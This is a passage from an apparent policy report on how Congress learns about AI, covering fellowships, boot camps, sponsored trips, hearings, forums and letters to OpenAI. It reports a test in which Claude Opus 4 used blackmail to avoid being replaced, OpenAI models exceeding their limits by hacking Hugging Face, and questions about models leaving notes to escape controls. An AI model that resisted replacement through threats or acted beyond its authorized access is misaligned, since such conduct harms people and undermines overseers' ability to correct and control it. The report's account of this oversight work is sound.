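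Foundations pay for much of this. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* page lists grants of $450,000 in both 2023 and 2026. The Knight Foundation's *TechCongress to promote better technology policy making and leadership in Congress* describes an earlier $1 million grant meant to expand the program from six fellows to 16 by 2020. TechCongress started 2026 with 16 fellows, the number planned for 2020, although Congress now spends far more time on AI than it did then.

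The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, places fellows in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon selects and pays the fellows and helps them find a host. They need no policy experience and, according to a notice from Rutgers University, get ten weeks of part-time remote training. By July 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, not all of whom had worked in Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones by late 2025.

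If an outside organization pays someone to work in a Senate office for more than four weeks, Senate Rule 41 requires the supervisor to tell the Senate Ethics Committee who is paying and how much. For a Horizon fellow, the supervisor would normally name Horizon. The supervisor doesn't have to report who funds Horizon, although most of the controversy was about those funders.

### The dispute over who pays the fellows

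Politico published two articles in late 2023 that raised opposite suspicions about fellows' pay. The first, by Brendan Bordelon in October, described a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers and covered Horizon and its main funder, Open Philanthropy. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary in Fortune, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from AI's present harms.

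The December article was about AAAS. According to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, Politico reported that technology companies including Microsoft and Google were supporting AAAS and so indirectly paying researchers who were helping Congress consider AI rules. The concern was that the companies would get rules that suited them.

Horizon received a lot of money for a new nonprofit. The Washington Examiner reports that Open Philanthropy provided its first $2.9 million and Good Ventures, another organization run by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that it was a conflict of interest for the AI industry to be "inserting its staffers into Congress". His description fits the corporate money at AAAS better than Horizon, which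 takes no corporate or government funding, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). Horizon is linked to the industry only indirectly, through Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic.

Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for their views, and that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization". Its head made similar points in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), soon after the first Politico article. Some fellows have published essays that criticize apocalyptic arguments about AI or oppose heavy regulation, which suggests that Horizon doesn't impose a view on them.

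This is a good answer to the charge that donors tell fellows what to do, but a weaker answer to concerns about who applies. People who already fear an AI catastrophe are probably more likely to hear about a program funded by donors who share that fear, and to want to join it. Horizon could therefore choose the best applicants without asking their opinions and still end up with a group unusually worried about AI. A survey of fellows before and after their placements could show whether this happens, but until someone runs one, essays by a few dissenters are weak evidence either way.

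The Washington Examiner's main example shows how hard it is to trace a fellow's influence. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped. Effective altruists, who make up much of Horizon's donor network, often favor chip controls because they worry about dangerous AI. Many national security conservatives also favor them, out of concern about China, so Banks could easily have introduced the bill without a fellow.

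Horizon's donors have become harder to identify since 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists Horizon's largest 2024 gifts as $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which pass on other people's money and don't have to name the donors publicly. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of Horizon's income still comes from people who fear an AI catastrophe.

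Conservatives have built their own programs. Hammond thinks technical talent is especially scarce on the right. His think tank runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which trains people who already work in Congress or the administration. It also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers that arranges dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

Transformer reported in June 2026 that some people still criticize fellowships for their links to the tech industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for this expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Congress sets its own budget, and salaries for the 15 fellows TechCongress placed would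 be a tiny part of it. Kosar suspects that members don't want to spend the money, partly because voters assume Congress already has too many staff.

### Stanford's boot camp

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has held a three-day Congressional Boot Camp on AI every summer since 2022. Aides who can't leave their jobs for a year can usually attend a course this short. The 2026 course ran from August 10 to 12, and HAI's booklet for it, *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contains the program and biographies of the speakers and of 24 staffers.

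The staffers were well chosen if the aim was to reach people who work on AI bills. They included Will Burns, who handles AI for Jay Obernolte and was working on a national framework that would preempt state laws. Ted Lieu's AI aide was on the list, along with one of Josh Hawley's lawyers, whose biography mentions a special interest in "AI alignment and control". Eleven of the 24 worked for Democrats, ten for Republicans and three for committees.

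The 15 main sessions covered data, chips, health care, robotics, schools, energy, national security, the law and AI agents, among other subjects. Staffers also visited a robotics center and a national physics laboratory. A one-hour session was about reducing risk, and its description covers driverless vehicles, autonomous aircraft, biased data and the difficulty of explaining what a system does. No session title mentions loss of control or catastrophic misuse, though the course took place less than a month after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Speakers may well have discussed the attack anyway, since Andy Zhang, who builds tests of how well AI agents can hack, was due to moderate the session on agents.

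Forty people were due to speak, not counting those who only moderated. The booklet identifies four of them by a job in industry: Nvidia's Jensen Huang, two people from investment firms and one from Google DeepMind. At least five of the professors also had company positions, which brings the total to at least nine of the 40. John Hennessy chairs Alphabet, Google's parent company. Fei-Fei Li runs an AI company, World Labs. Philip Wong advises the chipmaker TSMC, Condoleezza Rice sits on the board of the software company C3.ai, and Sanmi Koyejo works part-time at Google.

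How the organizers assigned these speakers to events matters more than the percentage. The three speakers in the session on business all worked for Google DeepMind or for investors in AI. Huang, who had declined to testify to the Senate Banking Committee in June, was a main speaker at a dinner about American-led innovation. The session on governance included Deborah Raji, who has spent years developing ways for outsiders to audit AI systems, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the government's AI Safety Institute. An aide who attended everything would have heard several critics of the industry, but no one from the advocacy groups that campaign on extinction risk.

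The funding sources are less clear. The organizers' note in the booklet thanks the speakers and staff but names no donor. LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA* lists the university as sponsor of the first AI boot camp and puts the cost at $51,349 for 24 staffers, or about $2,140 each. *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, a summary on the news aggregator Best of AI, attributes most of the 2023 funding to the McGovern Foundation, a charity. It also reports that Russell Wald, then head of HAI's policy division, said the division took no corporate money. Google and Microsoft do support HAI as a whole, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. Wald's rule keeps companies from paying for the course directly, but its organizers still work for an institute that needs those companies' goodwill.

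Stanford's AI boot camp for congressional staff had 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, according to LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024). Other universities have added short courses in Washington. Johns Hopkins taught about 50 staffers there in July 2024, and Princeton held sessions in May and June of that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024).

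What staffers learn can go out of date quickly. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told the first boot camp group in 2022 that his study of hundreds of occupations had found none in which machine learning could do every task, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. Brynjolfsson was on the program again in 2026, but an aide who attended only in 2022 would have missed most of what now worries Congress about AI.

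### Rules on privately paid travel

Congress treats the Stanford course as privately sponsored travel, under the same rules that apply when a trade group flies aides to visit its members. LegiStorm's *Privately financed travel increasingly focused on AI* (2024) found 24 trips with AI as a stated purpose in 2022, about 80 in 2023 and 89 by the summer of 2024. LegiStorm also recorded 24 staffers at the Stanford course in August 2022, so the course may account for all of that year's trips.

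House rules require paperwork both before and after a trip:

- The sponsor names each person it is inviting and explains why. It certifies that no registered federal lobbyist or foreign agent is paying for any of the trip, and states whether it accepted money from others to pay for it. A Clerk of the House form warns that a deliberate false statement may be a crime.
- The aide explains how the trip relates to the job and needs a letter of approval from the House Ethics Committee. If the sponsor employs a lobbyist and the aide wants to stay a second night, Clerk of the House paperwork asks why that night is necessary.
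- After the trip, the aide files the agenda, the approval letter and the sponsor's statement of what it spent, as another Clerk of the House form sets out. The public can read these filings.

The Senate has a similar system. A Senate certification form posted by CES, the Las Vegas electronics show, requires a list of all Senate invitees and, in some cases, a reason for staying a second night.

These rules require more disclosure about a three-day trip than Rule 41 does about a year-long fellow. Their main weakness is that a lobbyist who is barred from paying for a trip can still help run the nonprofit that pays for it. Capital News Service's *Lobbyists use nonprofits to sponsor trips for House* (2024) documented extensive links between lobbyists and such nonprofits and called them a blind spot. It also found that staffers took at least three-quarters of House trips.

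### The Austin trip

In late May 2026, the ITI Institute took a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas. The institute is a nonprofit whose parent, the Information Technology Industry Council, lobbies for technology companies. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes tours, dinners and briefings with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The council and its members want Congress to preempt state AI laws, limit developers' liability and keep safety standards voluntary.

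The aides included senior lawyers for the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that handles AI, a staffer for Tom Emmer, the third-ranking House Republican, and the legislative directors for Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who help lead the House Democrats' AI task force. The sponsor titled the trip "Building the American Tech Stack", according to a filing with the Clerk of the House (2026). The institute spent $1,774 on one aide's travel, lodging and meals, another Clerk of the House filing shows. Stanford had spent more per person four years earlier.

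On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large AI developers to undergo safety audits twice a year and stop states from passing new AI rules for three years. House filings date the aides' trip to May 26–28, so it ended a week before the draft came out, though Shaw writes that the gap was four days. The council's chief executive, Jason Oxman, praised the draft and said he looked forward to working with Congress on preemption. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that it would take away states' power to respond to real harms.

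This sequence does not show that the trip changed the bill. Staffers can't write 269 pages of legislation in a week, so most of the text must have existed before anyone flew to Austin. Obernolte had also argued for a national standard long before the trip. And the draft includes compulsory audits, while the council and its members were lobbying for voluntary standards. A clause that appeared only after the trip and matched a company's request would be better evidence, but congressional offices don't normally publish earlier drafts.

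The trip may have mattered more for any later changes to the discussion draft, since the committee lawyers who went to Austin would help decide which ones to recommend. They had just spent three days hearing how companies build AI and what those companies want from Congress. Supporters of state laws had no comparable chance to make their case on that trip.

Some of these aides could have heard other views elsewhere. Lieu's office sent one staffer to Austin and a different one to Stanford. In 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had a TechCongress fellow, sent a lawyer to Stanford and, according to a travel form filed with the Clerk of the House, had an aide on the Austin trip. Offices like these can compare what a professor, a chip company and a fellow tell them, unlike an office that sends one aide on one company tour.

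Other sponsors have closer ties to the companies on their itineraries. *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (Moore, 2025) reported that aides toured or attended conferences with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX in August 2025. The Innovative Future Collective, which a political fundraising firm for Senate Democrats set up in December 2024, has taken senior aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. Twelve of the 15 people on its advisory committee are current or recent corporate lobbyists, and at least six have lobbied for AI companies, according to *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026). Travel filings show that aides visited Meta, Amazon and the defense contractors Palantir and Anduril, but the collective publishes little about the AI policies they discussed there.

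## Hearings, forums and written questions

Courses and trips mostly reach staffers, but at hearings members of Congress themselves question companies and experts. Members have also tried closed forums, which allow longer conversations, and letters, in which they can ask for far more detail.

### How committees choose witnesses

Committee staffers look for suitable witnesses, members of the majority party can recommend others, and the chair decides whom to invite. Ban, Park and You explain in *How Are Politicians Informed?* that minority members have had the right since 1970 to call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. In practice, the minority often gets only one witness. The published U.S. House record of an AI hearing from the 2023–24 Congress lists five witnesses and marks one, the Harvard researcher Rumman Chowdhury, as a "Minority Witness".

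The three political scientists collected data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018 and sorted them by employer. About 25 percent were federal officials, 17 percent came from businesses and their trade associations, 8 percent from universities and think tanks, and 2 percent from labor unions. In House transcripts, officials and researchers used the highest proportion of words associated with analysis, though this is a crude measure because a witness can sound analytical and be wrong.

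Congress now hears from about a fifth as many witnesses as in the late 1970s. The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 seems to have worsened the shortage of experts. Ban and colleagues found that after the office's analysts were gone, the committees most reliant on Congress's own experts invited far fewer technical witnesses. A likely reason is that staffers need some expertise to know whom to invite.

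The witness list also depends on what the chair wants from the hearing. Committees exploring a subject invite more officials and researchers. Once there is a bill, they invite more trade associations, unions and membership groups, which can show who supports it. In September 2025, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on preempting state AI laws. Its chair, Darrell Issa, described the hearing as "perhaps the last" before a markup. All three Republican witnesses argued for preemption, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025).

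### Who testifies about AI

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covers six AI hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including Sam Altman's first appearance and the session with former lab employees. Leach classified each witness by affiliation, then searched 15 hours of testimony for recurring ideas.

Leach concludes that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and counts ten of sixteen as industry witnesses. But the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels only eight as solely industry. Another five have both industry and academic labels or worked in industry earlier. The industry share is therefore between 38 and 62 percent, depending on how one counts people like Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher who had called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

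Even the lower figure is more than twice the business share across all hearings. Three more of the 21 witnesses spoke for media companies or their trade associations, which Ban and colleagues would also count as business. None of the 21 worked for a federal agency, although federal officials are normally the largest group. These senators heard about frontier models without anyone from the government to say whether the companies' claims were right, though six hearings by one subcommittee can't represent all of Congress.

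Leach also found that senators tended to leave out caveats when they repeated what witnesses had said. Altman told the subcommittee that AI might one day help cure cancer, but added that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat. Blumenthal may have picked up the idea elsewhere. Leach also gives selected examples instead of counting how often this happened.

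Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) covers more hearings (28) but looks at topics rather than witnesses. The group used an AI model to sort the testimony and found that Republicans and Democrats talked about AI very differently. It also concluded that members moved during 2023 from discussing a new AI agency to discussing rules for particular uses. The group's corporate funders had good reason to welcome that change, so someone they don't fund should repeat the analysis.

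### Five minutes each

At a joint House and Senate hearing on AI, Representative David Schweikert told witnesses that "everyone gets five minutes" for opening statements, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. Under House rules, each member then usually has five minutes for questions and answers. Senate committees set their own limits, which are often similar.

A witness can use up most of a member's time with one long answer, and the next member usually changes the subject. This makes it hard to establish anything that takes several questions, such as what a lab tested, what it found, and why it released the model anyway. House committees can let a few members or staffers question a witness for longer, up to an hour in total, split equally between the parties. This format would suit a hearing about a failed safety test much better.

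Members sometimes use their five minutes to promote their party's agenda or explain how they intend to vote, rather than to learn from witnesses. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, where Altman was a witness, one senator attacked the Biden administration's approach to AI. The senator described government guidance documents for AI developers as "seemingly something out of Orwell", according to another transcript from Tech Policy Press. Voters and companies can learn from such statements where a senator stands, but the statements leave less time to find out what the witnesses know.

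Members can send witnesses written questions after a hearing, and the committee may print the answers with the transcript. These "questions for the record" get less attention than a televised exchange, but a company answering them has time to look up the facts and so has less excuse for being vague.

### A blackmail test reaches a hearing

On June 25, 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why America must lead in AI. One of the three witnesses was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy.

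A month earlier, Anthropic had published a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. Claude read emails saying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer kept it running. The testers had deliberately left it few other options. Days before the hearing, Anthropic reported that other companies' models also resorted to blackmail in some experiments, as Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* notes.

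Clark mentioned the blackmail result in his opening statement. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, went through the hearing member by member in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him. Clark said no, because Anthropic publishes this kind of research, and called for more of it and for close study of Chinese models. Dunn then asked about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers a change. Clark said testing for them would probably take about a month.

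"I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied.

He had good reason to say so, because publishing a result warns people about a problem but doesn't make a model less likely to blackmail someone. Clark may well have been right that Dunn's bank details were safe, since the blackmail had happened only in an artificial test. But his answer didn't establish how likely such behavior was outside the test, or whether Anthropic knew how to prevent it.

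Dunn could have asked how often Claude resorted to blackmail, whether it still did so when it had other options, and whether Anthropic had since reduced the behavior. Anthropic had already published a rate of 84 percent for one version of the test. A staffer who had read Anthropic's report could have included that figure in Dunn's first question, and Clark would have had to explain it.

Still, a result from a long technical document reached a member of Congress in about a month because Anthropic had chosen to publish it. A lab that ran the same test but didn't publish the result would not have been asked about it, so members who press only the more open companies may discourage openness.

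Other members ran out of time. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent superintelligence that the whole world would have to deal with. She had already used most of her five minutes on other subjects, and nobody had time to answer. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked what an international agreement on AI should contain. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, had just turned to superintelligence in his answer when Moulton's time ended.

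Transformer described the questioners as people who "seem to actually understand the technology". Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Mowshowitz was also encouraged by some of the questions, but pointed out that most of the hearing was about beating China. He thought Clark passed up several chances to tell members how serious Anthropic believed the risks were.

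### The AI Insight Forums

In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. He and three colleagues from both parties organized nine closed AI Insight Forums between September 13 and December 6. Fortune (2023) reported 165 guests in total. Senators moderated, and the guests could respond to each other, which hearing witnesses seldom get to do.

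Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were among the 22 guests at the first forum. About 60 percent of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies, according to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023). The others included Deborah Raji, an expert in AI auditing, and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO labor federation (German Marshall Fund, *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*).

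Later forums were more balanced. Of the 108 guests at the first six, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (which includes unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities. The last forum, on national security, leaned heavily toward technology and defense companies. Only three of its 21 guests came from civil liberties groups or unions.

More than 65 senators came to the first forum, but they could not ask questions and reporters could not attend. Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". The organizers, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, held forums instead of hearings because they wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom meet. They also published the guest lists and written statements. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Sen. Chuck Schumer's office,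 includes statements from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders could therefore read what guests had prepared, but not how they answered each other.

At the eighth forum, which covered catastrophic risk and was closed to the public, Schumer gave each of the 17 guests up to 30 seconds to estimate the probabilities of doom from AI and of a good outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Miller that several people had said the chance of doom was zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. This would be valuable evidence if anyone could check it against a transcript. Even then, it would not show that money had shaped their views, because people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it.

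Senators' attendance also fell. Apart from the four hosts, only two senators attended any part of the session on catastrophic risk. Some guests at the fourth forum complained that they had felt rushed. It had 16 guests and lasted two hours, which left seven and a half minutes for each.

Critics worried more generally that senators were treating executives as their teachers. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said executives such as Eric Schmidt, Google's former CEO, were encouraging the idea that AI is too hard for Congress to understand. She thought this moved responsibility from elected officials to the companies. Schmidt was one of two people who spoke at more than one forum.

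In May 2024, the four hosts published a 31-page policy roadmap. They wanted federal spending on AI outside defense to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. They mostly left regulation to the committees and asked them, among other things, to work out when developers should have to test a model before releasing it. More than two years later, Congress has done little to follow up, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The forums probably taught some senators a good deal, but they did not produce agreement on binding rules.

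### The House task force report

The House's task force on AI, which had 12 members from each party, consulted more than 100 experts during 2024. That December it published a report of more than 250 pages, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations on subjects including privacy, health care, energy, farming and government use of AI.

The members advised Congress to regulate AI step by step and to rely on agencies that already know a particular field, such as medicine or finance. They discussed whether Congress should preempt state laws but did not reach a conclusion, and they wrote little about loss of control. A report that 24 people from two parties must all accept tends to avoid their sharpest disagreements, and in 2024 most members considered loss of control a remote problem. The report is therefore of little help with the incidents of 2026.

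### What members mean by AI risk

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable, a less formal discussion than a hearing, with executives, academics and policy specialists. Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reprints a news account in which nearly every member had a different fear:

- James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, thought federal workers might be giving sensitive government data to chatbots.
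- William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about AI-made pornography that uses a real person's likeness.
- John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might stop US forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral.
- Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and the energy it consumes.
- Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on people in members' districts.
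- Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

All six would probably say they worry about AI risk, but no single bill would satisfy them all. Some of their concerns may conflict. For example, McGuire wants models that follow military orders, while many people who worry about misuse want models to refuse some orders. An advocate who hears that a member is "concerned about AI" still has to ask which risks the member means.

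The panelists could not settle Crane's question in the time they had. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he also wanted the government to fund serious research on AI safety. Beall, also on the panel, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security concerns about AI. Members heard several confident opinions but had little time to ask about the reasons for them.

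### The letters to OpenAI

Members of Congress can use letters to ask questions too detailed for a five-minute turn at a hearing. On August 10, 2026, Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 numbered questions, many with several parts, about its models' attack on Hugging Face. They also asked the company to release its logs and gave it two weeks to reply (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

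The members asked for the exact task and scoring rules that OpenAI had given the models, and for the reasoning the models produced before they chose to hack Hugging Face. They asked how often in the past year a model inside OpenAI had exceeded its authorized limits, and whether any model had left notes to help later models escape the company's controls. Finally, they asked what OpenAI still did not know. Whoever drafted the questions had read OpenAI's safety policies closely, and a company can't easily answer questions this specific with a general statement about taking safety seriously.

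OpenAI replied to Casar a week late and referred him to material that was already public. Two senators then made their own requests on September 10, ABC News reports. Josh Hawley opened an investigation through a subcommittee he chairs and wrote to Altman for more details. Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. His request was perhaps more practical, because those agencies have people who can interpret technical records and most Senate offices don't. OpenAI, through a spokesperson, answered both senators by pointing to the "detailed report" it had published.

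By early December, OpenAI had given its own account of the attack and cooperated with outside investigators who published theirs, but it had apparently still not made the full logs public. It may have told Hawley more in private.

Members sometimes put such questions to the government instead. On August 4, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration how it decides to restrict a frontier model, and under what legal authority. According to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), they gave officials 30 days to respond and let them put sensitive details in a classified annex. Casar's group could similarly let OpenAI show the logs to a committee in confidence, which would answer the objection that publishing them might help attackers.

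### If a company refuses

OpenAI had no legal duty to answer Casar. He and his cosigners wrote as individual members of the minority party, which can't issue subpoenas on its own. Hawley is in a stronger position because he chairs a subcommittee. It is a crime to lie about something important in a committee's authorized investigation, but that law probably doesn't cover a reply to a letter from individual members.

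A committee can subpoena documents or testimony, though its rules determine whether the chair can do so alone. If the company still refuses, the committee can ask the full House or Senate to hold it in contempt. The chamber can then refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. Conviction can bring a fine and, for a person, up to a year in prison. Either chamber can also ask a federal court to order the company to comply. This can take months or years, during which the lab may replace the model in question several times. Companies usually negotiate before it gets that far, so threatening a subpoena can be more effective than issuing one.

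Public pressure without a subpoena may also have some effect, but probably a modest one. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) found that improper federal payments fell after congressional hearings, though only slightly compared with the size of the problem. Unlike federal agencies, OpenAI doesn't depend on Congress for its budget, but it wants Congress to pass a national safety law that it can accept, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the people questioning it.

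Democrats are due to take a majority in January 2027, and a committee with a Democratic chair could then send Casar's 23 questions to OpenAI again, with a subpoena.

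## What constituents tell their representatives

Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million emails, calls and other messages a year. That is about 150,000 per member, or more than 400 a day, though some are only requests for tours. No member could read them all, so a voter's opinion about AI usually reaches the member as part of a tally.

### From a phone call to a tally

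Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues interviewed 18 senior staffers in 2017 for *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, which describes how offices produce these totals. A staffer enters each call, email and letter in a database and labels it by subject and by whether the person supports or opposes a bill. Many offices use contact details to screen out people who live outside the district or state. Some also record who comes to town halls.

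Before a vote or a speech, staffers search the database to see how many people got in touch and which side they took. In some offices, staffers also meet weekly with the member to go over the subjects they have heard about most, according to *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018).

What an office learns from counting messages depends on how it categorizes them. When Republicans tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, one chief of staff sorted messages into three groups: people who supported the repeal bill, people who opposed it because they wanted to keep the act, and people who opposed it because it didn't go far enough. A simple count for and against would have combined the last two groups, even though they wanted opposite things.

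Members and staffers also learn from meetings in their districts. They note what people ask at town halls, and local staffers go to meetings of Rotary clubs, county boards and chambers of commerce. These audiences probably include a larger share of business owners and retired people than the district as a whole.

Offices hear almost nothing from voters on most subjects. Staffers then ask organized groups for their views, which Henderson and colleagues call "provoked petitioning". For an obscure question about AI, such as who should be allowed to audit a frontier model, this probably means asking a trade association or an advocacy group.

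### Form messages and personal ones

Advocacy groups often write emails that supporters only have to sign. In the House, these emails arrive through a separate channel, which makes them easy to set aside. One chief of staff told Henderson and colleagues that a constituent who received a reply to such an email denied ever writing to the office. The constituent had apparently forgotten signing the email.

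The researchers also surveyed 101 senior staffers in August 2016 to test how they treat letters. Each staffer imagined receiving letters about a bill and rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to mention the letters to the member. The researchers randomly varied the number of letters, their wording and who had sent them.

Two letters scored 2.08 on average, 20 letters scored 3.00 and 200 letters scored 3.44, so most of the increase came between 2 and 20 letters. Letters with similar wording scored about half a point lower than letters with different wording, and staffers gave them less weight in their advice, though they considered both kinds equally representative of the district. Staffers seem to discount form letters because signing one takes little effort and so shows little about how much the sender cares.

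Email has made this problem worse. Neblo (2025) told the same House subcommittee that most people who contact Congress use low-effort digital channels, which can make their messages seem less authentic to staffers. *Constituent Services*, a guide from 5 Calls, a nonprofit that helps people phone Congress, encourages callers to describe what is happening to them personally. Such an account is more useful to a staffer than another signature because it may contain a fact the office didn't know.

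### What voters know about AI

Voters can answer some questions about AI that lab employees and academics can't answer for them. They know whether their electricity bill has gone up since a data center opened, whether a scammer has phoned them using a copy of a grandchild's voice, and whether their employer has stopped hiring. They can also tell their representatives how much AI matters to them compared with rent or health care.

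Voters usually can't say how likely a model is to escape from a test or help someone build a weapon. Some are engineers who work on such problems, but most have read the same news as their representatives. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder, who has researched AI's effects on jobs, stopped in the street when she saw the extinction warnings on her phone after taking her children to school. If Kinder had called her senator that morning, the call would have been good evidence that the warnings frightened people, including someone who knew the field, but no evidence that the warnings were right. Even a thousand callers who had all read Jacob Coxon's post would tell the senator nothing about the risk that Coxon didn't already know.

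Voters have a say in how much risk is acceptable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that a researcher may use "10 percent" as shorthand for deep uncertainty about a new technology, while people outside the labs hear it as they would a warning about a plane. Voters can decide without technical training that a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is too high, but judging whether that figure is right takes a good deal of training, and even experts disagree about it.

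### Organized messages about AI

ControlAI, which also briefs congressional offices, says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. ControlAI counts these messages itself and doesn't say how many were emails, how many were calls, or how many went to Congress. If all of them did, each member would have received about 365, fewer than an average office gets from all sources in a day. Since each voter in a state can contact one representative and two senators, 65,000 people or fewer could have sent all 195,000 messages.

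But 365 messages about one bill would probably be enough for a staffer to mention them to the member, especially if they didn't all use the same words. The senders also clearly ask the member to support a law against developing superintelligence.

Other campaigns ask for several things at once. 5 Calls writes scripts for people to read to congressional offices, and in September 2026 it was promoting two on AI. The script in *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* tells callers to choose one to three of six requests, which include a ban on superintelligence, the AI Kill Switch Act, attention to the land, water and energy that data centers use, and a special congressional committee on AI. An office that logs every call as "supports AI regulation" can't distinguish callers worried about extinction from those worried about the water supply.

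The script also tells people who leave a voicemail to give their full street address so that the office will count the call. This is sensible advice because offices screen out people who aren't constituents.

### What volunteers bring to meetings

Some voters meet their representatives in person. PauseAI, a largely volunteer movement that wants to halt the training of the most powerful AI models, encourages its supporters to do this. There seems to be no public count of these meetings.

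*Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) offers volunteers a four-page handout to leave with a congressional office and a one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* for their own use. Both were made with resources from ControlAI and PauseAI. The handout covers who is worried about AI, how fast it is improving, how models have misbehaved and what the government could do.

The cheat sheet is nearly a complete script. It divides a 30-minute meeting into five parts. The visitor spends two minutes thanking the staffer and establishing credibility, then explains who is concerned, introduces a few ideas about AI, discusses solutions and makes a request. The sheet also supplies memorable phrases, statistics, analogies and replies to eleven common objections. A volunteer who follows it closely will say very little beyond what ControlAI or PauseAI has already said.

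Some of its advice would make any visitor more useful to a staffer. It tells volunteers to admit when they don't know something, to give every audience the same message, and to listen. But some of the material is wrong or misleading:

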